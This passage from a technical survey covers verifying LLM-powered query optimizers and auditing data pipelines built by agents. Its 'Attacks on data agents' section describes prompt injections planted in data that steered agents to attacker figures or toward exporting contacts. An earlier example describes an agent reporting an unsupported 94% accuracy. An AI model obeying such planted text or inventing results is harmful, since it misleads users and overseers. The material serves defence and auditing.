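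The plans are also not equivalent under Logos's definition, which allows a query to have several correct answers and compares the sets of possible results. If the model can return either yes or no for r₄, pushdown has two possible results and pull-up without a cache has 2¹⁰⁰, one for each subset of the 100 orders. The definition also ignores how likely each result is, so it can't distinguish a filter that accepts a fire review 99% of the time from one that accepts it 1% of the time. Logos itself doesn't cover LLM calls, because it requires an exact definition of every function in a query.

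Proving that two plans are equivalent gives the user only part of what they need. A proof shows that the optimizer added no errors, but the accuracy of the verdicts needs separate evidence. Pushdown and pull-up with the threshold of 0.5 are provably equivalent, and both miss 100 of the 142 correct orders. Snowflake's labelling joins often gave better answers than the joins they replaced, but a prover would reject them as not equivalent.

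### How SEMA-SQL checks its plans

*SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already uses this argument while optimizing queries. The system, which is unrelated to Qi and colleagues' Sema, turns an English question into a query with LLM functions. Its optimizer considers moving each LLM function to a later point in the plan and uses an SMT solver to check whether the new plan is equivalent to the old one.

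Their example asks how many Asian drivers took part in the 2008 Malaysian Grand Prix. An LLM decides from a driver's nationality whether the driver is Asian. The original plan asks this about every driver in the database, and the new plan asks it only about those who drove in that race. The check works as follows:

1. The system creates two tables with one row each and fills them with symbols instead of values. The driver has the identifier v₁ and the nationality v₂. The race entry has the driver identifier v₄.
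2. It works out when the first plan returns a row. The filter requires isAsian(v₂), and the join then requires v₁ = v₄.
3. It does the same for the second plan, which requires v₁ = v₄ first and isAsian(v₂) afterwards.
4. The solver confirms that the two combined conditions are always the same.

If the solver runs out of time or can't decide, the system keeps the original plan. One row per table is enough in this example because the filter and the join treat each pair of rows independently. It would not be enough for every rewrite. For instance, a query returns the same result with or without DISTINCT when every table has a single row.

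The check assumes that isAsian is one function. Lin and colleagues say in a footnote that LLMs may be random in practice but that they treat LLM functions as deterministic for this purpose. In their formal definition, however, the output of an LLM function comes from a probability distribution, so the proof covers a simpler kind of function than the one they define.

For filters, SEMA-SQL's executor makes the assumption fairly safe. It collects the distinct nationalities, asks the LLM about each one once and joins the answers back to the table. All Japanese drivers therefore get the same answer, and moving the filter changes only which nationalities the system asks about. A second run may still give a different answer.

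The assumption is much harder to justify for joins. To match seven nationalities with 32 countries, the system needs five calls instead of 224, because each prompt contains a batch of up to ten values from each side. The LLM's decision on whether "British" matches "UK" can then depend on the other values in the prompt. An LLM also chooses the batch size after seeing three sample rows from each table and the number of distinct values. If the optimizer moves another filter below the join, these inputs change, and the batches may change too. SEMA-SQL's proof does not account for these effects.

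SEMA-SQL also replaces some LLM functions with ordinary SQL. For example, it replaces a function that checks whether a user is an Aquarius with a condition that accepts birthdays from 20 January to 18 February. Lin and colleagues call the result equivalent, but they rely on an LLM's judgement rather than a solver. A solver that knew nothing about isAquarius could not prove the equivalence, because the function might reject 25 January. The replacement probably improves the answer, since a date range gives the same result every time, but a slightly wrong range can misclassify everyone born on a boundary date.

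### Proving a rule once

SEMA-SQL calls a solver during optimization, which takes time for every query. An optimizer can instead prove each rewrite rule once and then apply it without proving it again. *An Extensible and Verifiable Language for Query Rewrite Rules* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleScript, a language for doing this. A rule in RuleScript is a pair of patterns that contain unknown tables, functions and conditions.

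Suppose the retailer wants the total spending of each customer who has ever written a one-star review. The database can add up every customer's orders and then drop the customers without such a review. Or it can first drop the orders of those customers and then add up the rest, which leaves less to add. The rule for going from the first plan to the second looks roughly like this, where a semi-join keeps the left-hand rows that have at least one match on the right:

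```text
before   SemiJoin( P(key, y),   Aggregate(G, A, L),   R )
after    Aggregate( G, A,   SemiJoin( P(G(x), y), L, R ) )

L, R   any two tables or subqueries, with rows x and y
G      any function that assigns a row to a group, here its customer
A      any aggregate, here the sum of the amounts
P      any condition on the group's key and a row of R
```

RuleScript replaces the semi-join with its definition, a filter that keeps x if R contains a matching row. It passes both patterns to QED, which must show that they are equivalent for all possible L, R, G, A and P. The rule is correct because P depends only on an order's group key. All orders of one customer have the same key, so they pass or fail together, and the customer's total either stays the same or disappears. If P could also depend on the total, the plans could differ, but the declared type of P rules this out.

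The rule also covers a semantic condition on the review, such as "reports a battery fire", provided the condition always gives the same result for the same review. If the engine calls the LLM again for each order, the query can return a wrong total, which is worse than a missing row. Suppose Ann has written one review and has three orders, for $20, $30 and $50. The first plan either reports her total as $100 or omits her. In the second plan, the LLM could accept the review for the first two orders and reject it for the last, so the query would report that Ann has spent $50 instead of $100.

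Pan and colleagues rewrote 33 of the 91 core rules in Apache Calcite, an open-source optimizer framework, and QED proved each one within five seconds. The other 58 either simplify expressions within a condition, which the language doesn't cover, or use operators that QED doesn't support, such as sorting, window functions and sampling. Queries that use an LLM to rank rows would therefore need a different prover.

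To use a rule, a database needs an adapter that recognises the pattern in a real plan and builds the new plan. Pan and colleagues wrote adapters for three systems and tested them, but did not verify them. The proof holds only if P is a function, so an adapter should apply the rule to an LLM condition only when the engine reuses the LLM's verdicts. Pan and colleagues did not test LLM conditions.

### Comparing an engine with itself

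A proof about a rule doesn't show that the database implements it correctly, so developers also test the running system. The difficulty is that for a random query on random data, nobody knows the right answer. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, get around this by asking the same database twice. Their method is known as NoREC. For the fire reviews, the two queries would be:

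```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Reviews
WHERE SEM(text, 'reports a battery fire');

SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN SEM(text, 'reports a battery fire')
           THEN 1 ELSE 0 END)
FROM Reviews;
```

The database can optimize the first query, for instance by using an index. The second has no WHERE clause, so the database must evaluate the condition on every row, which leaves little to optimize. The two numbers should be equal, so a difference means a bug. In five months of testing, this comparison found 51 optimization bugs: 39 in SQLite, seven in CockroachDB, five in MariaDB and none in PostgreSQL.

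The method requires the condition to give the same value wherever it appears in a query, so Rigger and Su left out functions such as those that return random numbers or the current time. An LLM filter would cause frequent false alarms. If the model sampled its verdicts on Kim's five reviews, using the confidences as probabilities, the two counts would differ 64% of the time in a correct engine. Equal counts would prove little, because in about 14% of runs they would match even though the two queries had accepted different reviews.

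A related method, ternary logic partitioning (TLP), splits a query into three parts, which return the rows where a condition is true, false and NULL. Together, the parts must return all the rows. If each part made its own LLM calls, r₄ would have a 21% chance of appearing in both the "true" and "false" parts, and a 21% chance of appearing in neither.

Newer testers still exclude nondeterministic queries. *Detecting DBMS Bugs with Context-Sensitive Instantiation and Multi-Plan Execution* (2023) runs several plans for the same query and compares their results. Testing semantic operators requires this comparison, but the method skips it for nondeterministic statements. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) also excludes random and time-dependent functions. *Scaling Automated Database System Testing* (2025) reports 140 logic bugs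 in 18 systems, 133 found with TLP and seven with NoREC, though its developers used TLP first. No tester built for AI functions seems to have been published.

*Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Argus, a system that comes close to what such a tester would need. An LLM generates pairs of query templates with gaps for tables and conditions. SQLSolver proves each pair equivalent with made-up columns in the gaps, and Argus then fills the gaps with real expressions, including functions that SQLSolver doesn't support. This method applies the argument about unknown functions, and it found 36 logic bugs in five heavily tested databases. A semantic filter could fill a gap for a condition in the same way, but only if it always gave the same verdict on the same input, because Argus excludes nondeterministic expressions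 too.

### Replaying recorded verdicts

The tests would work again if both queries used the same recorded verdicts instead of calling the model. Zhang and Rigger (2025), in *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, have built the closest existing method, though not for LLM calls. Their tool evaluates a condition on every row, writes the results into the query as constants and compares the new query with the original. It found 24 new logic bugs in five databases, 11 of which the earlier methods they examined could not have detected. Applied to the retailer's query, it would give:

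```sql
SELECT Orders.*
FROM Orders JOIN Reviews ON Orders.product = Reviews.product
WHERE CASE Reviews.text
        WHEN 'text of r1' THEN TRUE
        WHEN 'text of r2' THEN TRUE
        WHEN 'text of r3' THEN TRUE
        WHEN 'text of r4' THEN FALSE
        WHEN 'text of r5' THEN FALSE
      END
```

This query must return 47 orders. However, the optimizer now sees an ordinary condition, so the code that places, caches and batches LLM calls never runs. To test that code, the developers can keep the original query and replace the model behind it:

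1. Run the condition once on every distinct review with the real model, and store each verdict under the instruction and the review's text.
2. Connect the engine to a stand-in that looks up the stored verdict instead of calling the model.
3. Make the engine run the query with each available plan.
4. Compare the results row by row.

Pushdown makes five lookups and pull-up without a cache makes 150, but both must return the same 47 orders. Any difference in the orders returned comes from the engine. For example, if its cache identifies verdicts only by the review's text, a second filter for "mentions a refund" would get the verdicts about fires, and the result would depend on which filter ran first.

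A tester can also make the stand-in return errors. If the call for r₂ fails, its 40 orders belong in the NULL part of the TLP test, but an engine that treated the failure as a "no" would put them in the "false" part.

The stand-in for the LLM doesn't need to give real verdicts, because equivalent plans should agree for every function. It can hash the instruction and the text and answer yes if the hash is even. This requires no LLM calls, and changing the hash function gives a new function to test the plans with.

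Some rewrites produce prompts that aren't in the recording. For example, a merged prompt has a new instruction, and the prompt for a labelling join requests a list instead of a yes or no. When an entry is missing, the stand-in should report an error instead of silently calling the real model, because this means the engine has replaced the function with another one.

Prompts that contain several reviews are harder to replay. If the stand-in looks up each review separately, each review gets the same verdict under every plan, so the test can't detect whether reviews in the same prompt affect each other's verdicts. If it looks up the whole prompt, nearly every change of plan produces a prompt with no stored answer.

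Replay can also separate an engine's effects from the model's. In Kim's example of thresholds fitted to a plan's own rows, the answers would still differ under replay, even with the scores and the judge's verdicts recorded and the sampling fixed, so the optimizer causes that difference. PLOP's developers believe the model's randomness explains why its answers differ from those of the unoptimized engine. If the two engines returned identical rows under replay, that would support their explanation.

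## Auditing data pipelines that agents write or run

Replaying recorded verdicts can show that an engine ran a query correctly, but not that it was the right query to run. LLM agents increasingly write these queries. An agent works in a loop in which the model runs a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. According to *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal agent to query 70,000 datasets.

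Suppose the retailer asks an agent how many reviews describe a defect that already has a recall notice. The agent could write a program that searches for words such as "fire" and runs without a model, or one that calls an LLM for each review. Or it could query the database itself, choosing each query after seeing the previous result, and then report a number. The table shows what an auditor can do in each case.

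| Design | Prove | Replay | Sample | Only log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | that the code matches a trusted query or a formal rule | the whole run, on the same data | whether the search finds the right reviews | why the agent chose these words |
| Code with LLM calls | the ordinary steps around the calls | everything after the calls, from saved verdicts | the verdicts | the state of a hosted model during a call |
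| Agent session | each query separately | each query, on a snapshot of the data | final answers, by repeating the task | why the agent chose its next step |

Real systems mix these designs. *Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that builds a pipeline from ordinary and semantic operators and can run a semantic operator as an LLM call, a generated program or a comparison of embeddings. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes replacing LLM operators with Python code to save money. An auditor therefore needs the version of the pipeline that ran.

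### Code that runs without a model

Generated code is the easiest to audit because anyone can rerun it and get the same result, including the same mistakes. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, agents relied almost entirely on regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients. In a set of patents, dates appeared in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". No agent wrote patterns that covered all the forms, and none answered any question about the patents correctly.

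A pipeline can also run without errors and still produce wrong results. *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes a pipeline at InMarket that ran for eleven days without an alert while its audience counts were 40% wrong. An ad network had renamed a field, so a join no longer found matching rows. A client noticed first, because a campaign was performing badly. The same change would break an agent's code. Tracking the share of rows matched in the join would probably have revealed the problem on the first day.

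Some faults are visible in the code before it runs. Suppose the retailer's address table has one row for each address a customer has had. Ann has three orders worth $100 in total and has moved once. If an agent joins orders to addresses by customer, each of her orders appears twice and her total doubles to $200.

*Grain Theory* (2026) presents an algorithm, CalcG, that looks for such errors. The grain of a table is what one row stands for, expressed here as the columns that identify it:

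```text
Orders                            {order}
Addresses                         {customer, valid_from}
Orders ⋈ Addresses on customer    {order, valid_from}
Intended result                   {order}
```

CalcG calculates the grain of the result by applying one rule per operation, starting from the source tables, and compares it with the grain the designer declared. Here they differ, so the pipeline is wrong. Using only the current addresses fixes it, because each order then matches one address. CalcG needs only the table definitions, and its running time grows with the length of the pipeline. The usual test, which builds the result and looks for duplicate keys, takes longer on larger tables and misses the error if nobody in the test data has moved.

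If the pipeline then adds up spending per customer, the result has one row per customer, as intended, but Ann's total is still $200. The auditor therefore has to check the grain just before the sum as well as the final grain.

This kind of proof also works for LLM operators. A semantic filter removes rows but doesn't change what a row stands for, and a semantic join produces one row per matching pair, so the proof holds even if the model answers differently on every run. One exception would be a labelling join in which the model lists the same match twice and the engine keeps both. The grain doesn't show whether any verdict is right.

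### Letting the model edit the plan but not run it

In *Confining Nondeterminism*, Kim and Ailamaki (2026) propose a stricter separation between model and pipeline for agents that do research. In their example, a researcher asks whether training on altered copies of images improves a classifier, and the agent reports an accuracy of 94%, which appears in no execution log.

In their design, the project is a graph of processing steps with a stored version of every input, program and result. The model can only edit this graph. A separate executor runs the steps and never calls the model. Five rules govern the boundary:

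1. Every step returns identical output, byte for byte, for the same inputs.
2. The system never overwrites a stored result or log entry.
3. The model's edits are the only random part of the system.
4. If someone repeats a request and the relevant part of the project hasn't changed, the system reuses the earlier edit without calling the model.
5. Only executed steps can add results. If the model claims an accuracy of 94%, it can at most add an evaluation step, and the project stores whatever that step computes.

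An auditor could then trace any number to the code and data behind it. The system would also flag results that are out of date. For example, if someone changed the program that alters the images, the system would mark the affected training run and its evaluation as stale, but not the baseline.

Kim and Ailamaki compare the model to a query optimizer, whose poor choices usually only slow a query down. The comparison is imperfect because two edits made for the same request can compute different things. If the agent's search pattern omits "smoke", for example, the executor counts the wrong reviews, even though the count is exact, reproducible and fully documented. Kim and Ailamaki acknowledge that the model can still be wrong about what to try next, and the auditor still has to judge whether the plan answers the question.

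The paper describes a design, with prototype results to follow. The first rule may also be hard to meet for steps that run on GPUs, because rounding there can vary between runs.

### When no code can make the judgement

Keeping the model out of the executor works only if code can do the task. *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 analysis requests on spreadsheets of about 200 rows. One agent could call an LLM from its code, while another had to express every judgement as ordinary code. A judge model compared their outputs with a reference. The table's first three rows give the share of outputs that were at least as good as the reference, and the last row counts complete deliverables.

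| Task | With LLM calls | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Field extraction | 98.9% | 90.6% |
| Generating values under rules on format or number | 89.1% | 35.0% |
| Semantic filtering | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The reference came from another run of the researchers' own system, so the comparison favours the agent with LLM calls, but the gap in generation is too large for that bias alone to explain. Methods based on word lists, for instance, mislabelled sarcastic feedback. In classification the gap was only two points, so generated code may be good enough for some tasks, and testing it on a labelled sample would show which.

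Xie and colleagues recommend saving the model's output as a column and doing everything else with exact code. Suppose an analyst wants to sort complaints by frustration and then test whether frustration predicts how long they take to resolve. A semantic sort returns the complaints in order but not their scores, so the second step has to call the model again and may get different scores. If the model scores each complaint once and the pipeline saves the scores, both steps use the same numbers.

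This also answers one of Kim and Ailamaki's objections to semantic operators, that nothing remains after the query to reuse or audit. Their rules allow LLM output to enter a project as versioned data, so a table of saved verdicts could presumably serve as an input. It could not count as a result, because no deterministic step computed it.

A saved score can still depend on the other rows in its prompt. The system by Xie and colleagues puts many rows into one prompt, so it made about four LLM calls per task, compared with at least 157 for a system built on LOTUS.

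### Agents that choose each next query

Agent sessions are the hardest to audit because the plan exists only as the series of choices the agent made. To test such agents, Ma and colleagues wrote 104 questions over 17 datasets, based on interviews with six enterprises building data agents. Each question needs data from at least two databases, and the same item often has a different identifier in each. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, was right in 57% of attempts. For about 30% of questions, averaged across datasets, it failed all five attempts. The scoring was lenient, since an answer could pass with wrong information alongside the correct result.

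A second model attributed 57% of the wrong answers to poor execution of a sound plan, 31% to a wrong plan, and 11% to use of the wrong data. A human reviewer fully agreed with the model's classification in 20 of 30 cases, so the order of these causes is more reliable than the percentages.

The logs of failed sessions can look better than those of careful ones. In one dataset on government spending, the researchers had put random character errors into the column that joins the tables. Agents that received a hint about the errors made many calls to resolve them. Without the hint, agents never discovered the errors, made fewer calls and returned a wrong answer. Hints could also mislead agents. In another dataset, an agent abandoned a correct answer because of a warning that applied to other questions.

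Newer models than these are now available and probably do better. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) reports that data agents improve with each generation of models but still lack knowledge about the particular data they work with. The retailer's agent might not know, for example, that the orders table includes cancelled orders. If somebody writes such facts down, the agent doesn't have to rediscover them in each session, and the auditor can check its queries against them.

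### Attacks on data agents

An agent that reads a database can read text an attacker put there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, identify eight vulnerabilities. They did not test the classical checks in the last column, so those entries are inferences from how the checks work.

| Vulnerability | Example | Would a classical check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the wrong source | a planted file says to multiply revenue by 1.5 | no, unless someone has declared which definition counts |
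| Not verifying sources | a note in a table tells the agent to export customer contacts | access rules can block the export but not a false fact |
| Costly queries | the agent compares 30 million customers with each other | yes, with a cost or time limit |
| Engines that calculate differently | a defect rate is 0 in SQL and 0.037 in Python | yes, with a check of data types |
| Endless chains of queries | the agent keeps refining a search with no stopping rule | a budget stops the chain but can't judge its value |
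| Forgetting a policy | after a long session, the agent returns records it first refused to show | yes, if the database enforces the policy |
| Too many privileges | the agent's shared account opens tables the user may not see | yes, with separate permissions for each user |
| Leaks from combined answers | two permitted totals reveal one person's tax | not with checks on single queries |

The defect rate is an illustration, for 37 defects among 1,000 items. Many SQL databases divide two integers as integers and drop the remainder:

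```sql
SELECT 37 / 1000;      -- 0
SELECT 37.0 / 1000;    -- 0.037
```

An attacker can ask the agent to compute the rate in both languages and make the results agree, and the agent may then loop for a long time. Replaying each calculation would not reveal a fault, because each result is correct under its engine's rules. A check that flags the division of two integers would find the cause before either calculation runs.

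Wang and colleagues then built 350 attacks and ran 3,075 tests on six systems, including Databricks' Genie Code and a BigQuery agent, both tested in May 2026. Databricks blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent take forbidden actions. But attacks that planted a document contradicting the database brought the agent's answer to within 10% of the attacker's figure in 80% of tests on Databricks and 84% to 88% on BigQuery. These attacks exploit the first vulnerability in the table, which classical checks help least against. The retailer can reduce the risk by declaring one official definition of each figure and recomputing the agent's answer from it.

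### A database of agent runs

To investigate a session afterwards, an auditor needs a searchable record of it. *TrajectoryDB* proposes a database for this purpose. It would store each session as a hierarchy of user turns, model calls, messages and tool results, with branches for any additional agents that the first one starts. The system doesn't exist yet, but the proposal describes questions that it should answer:

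- Which step was the first to break a rule?
- Which tool calls followed a claim that nothing in the session supported?
- Did the agent break a rule because a summary of the earlier conversation had left it out?
- Which stored judgements need a new check because the judge model has changed?

The third question matters because agents shorten their own context in long sessions by summarizing it. To answer the question, the database must rebuild exactly what the model saw before and after the summary. In a sample of 5,951 sessions from a service that the proposal's developers run, about 36% branched into several versions of their context, and those sessions account for over 80% of all versions. A log that stores only each new message would not be enough to reconstruct these versions.

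One question that requires no LLM is whether a reported number came from an executed query. With suitable tables, an auditor could search for numbers that did not:

```sql
SELECT a.session, a.number
FROM Answers a
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT * FROM ToolResults t
  WHERE t.session = a.session
    AND t.step < a.step
    AND t.number = a.number);
```

This applies Kim and Ailamaki's fifth rule after the fact. It would also flag numbers the agent had rounded, so someone has to look at the results. A match doesn't show that the query behind the number was the right one.

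*Taxi* (2026) describes a simpler system that already supports much of this. It stores the full text of every step and lets people or models search it with SQL, for instance to count how often a tool error occurs. To answer questions about meaning, such as whether a claim had support, the auditor would need an LLM judge, whose verdicts would also need checking.

### An audit of three steps

More than a quarter of executives in one survey said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company (Gaetano 2026, *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). The survey covers AI output in general, not just data pipelines.

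Suppose an agent wrote this pipeline to answer the retailer's question about recalls, and it runs on 10,000 reviews. The numbers are invented.

```text
1  Extract   An LLM copies the sentence that describes a defect,
             or returns nothing.
2  Join      An LLM decides which of 20 recall notices, if any,
             are about the same defect.
3  Count     SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT review) FROM Matches
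```

The first step finds a sentence in 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews. The second step accepts 440 pairs of a review and a notice, which involve 400 different reviews, so the pipeline reports 400.

**Extract.** Code can check that every review has a record, that no call failed, and that each extracted sentence appears word for word in its review. These checks don't show whether the model missed any defects, so people read a random 300 of the 9,000 reviews from which it extracted no sentence. If they find none that belongs in the count, the formula for audit samples limits the number of missed reviews to about 88, with 95% confidence. If they find one, the limit rises to about 140.

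**Join.** Only 1,000 reviews reached this step, so people can check all of them against the notices. They should read the full reviews, because the model may have copied the wrong sentence, and they should not see the model's verdicts. They also have to agree beforehand whether smoke without flames counts as a battery fire. Suppose they find that 20 of the 400 counted reviews match no notice and 12 of the other 600 match one. The corrected count is 400 − 20 + 12 = 392. If the model matched a review with the wrong notice, this total would still be right, but counts per notice would be wrong.

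The table of matches has one row per pair, so counting its rows would give 440. The query counts distinct reviews instead, and a grain check confirms this without reading the data. Rerunning the query on the saved matches must return 400.

| Step | Evidence an auditor would accept | Error left over |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | a record for every review, an exact check of each copied sentence, and 300 reviews read by people | up to about 88 missed reviews |
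| Semantic join | saved verdicts, and all 1,000 reviews read by people | mistakes by the readers |
| Count | a grain check and a rerun on the saved matches | none, given the matches |

The true count is therefore between 392 and 480, if the readers made no mistakes. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from reviews that never reached the join. Reading 900 of them instead of 300 would lower the limit from 88 to 28 and narrow the range to 392–420. At one minute per review, this would raise the reading time from about 22 hours to 32.

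If the agent had written a search pattern for the first step, the auditor could rerun that step exactly but would still have to read the same sample. If the agent had worked out the answer in a session, the auditor would also have to check the log to see whether the 400 came from this query and whether the agent had tried other definitions of a defect before choosing this one.
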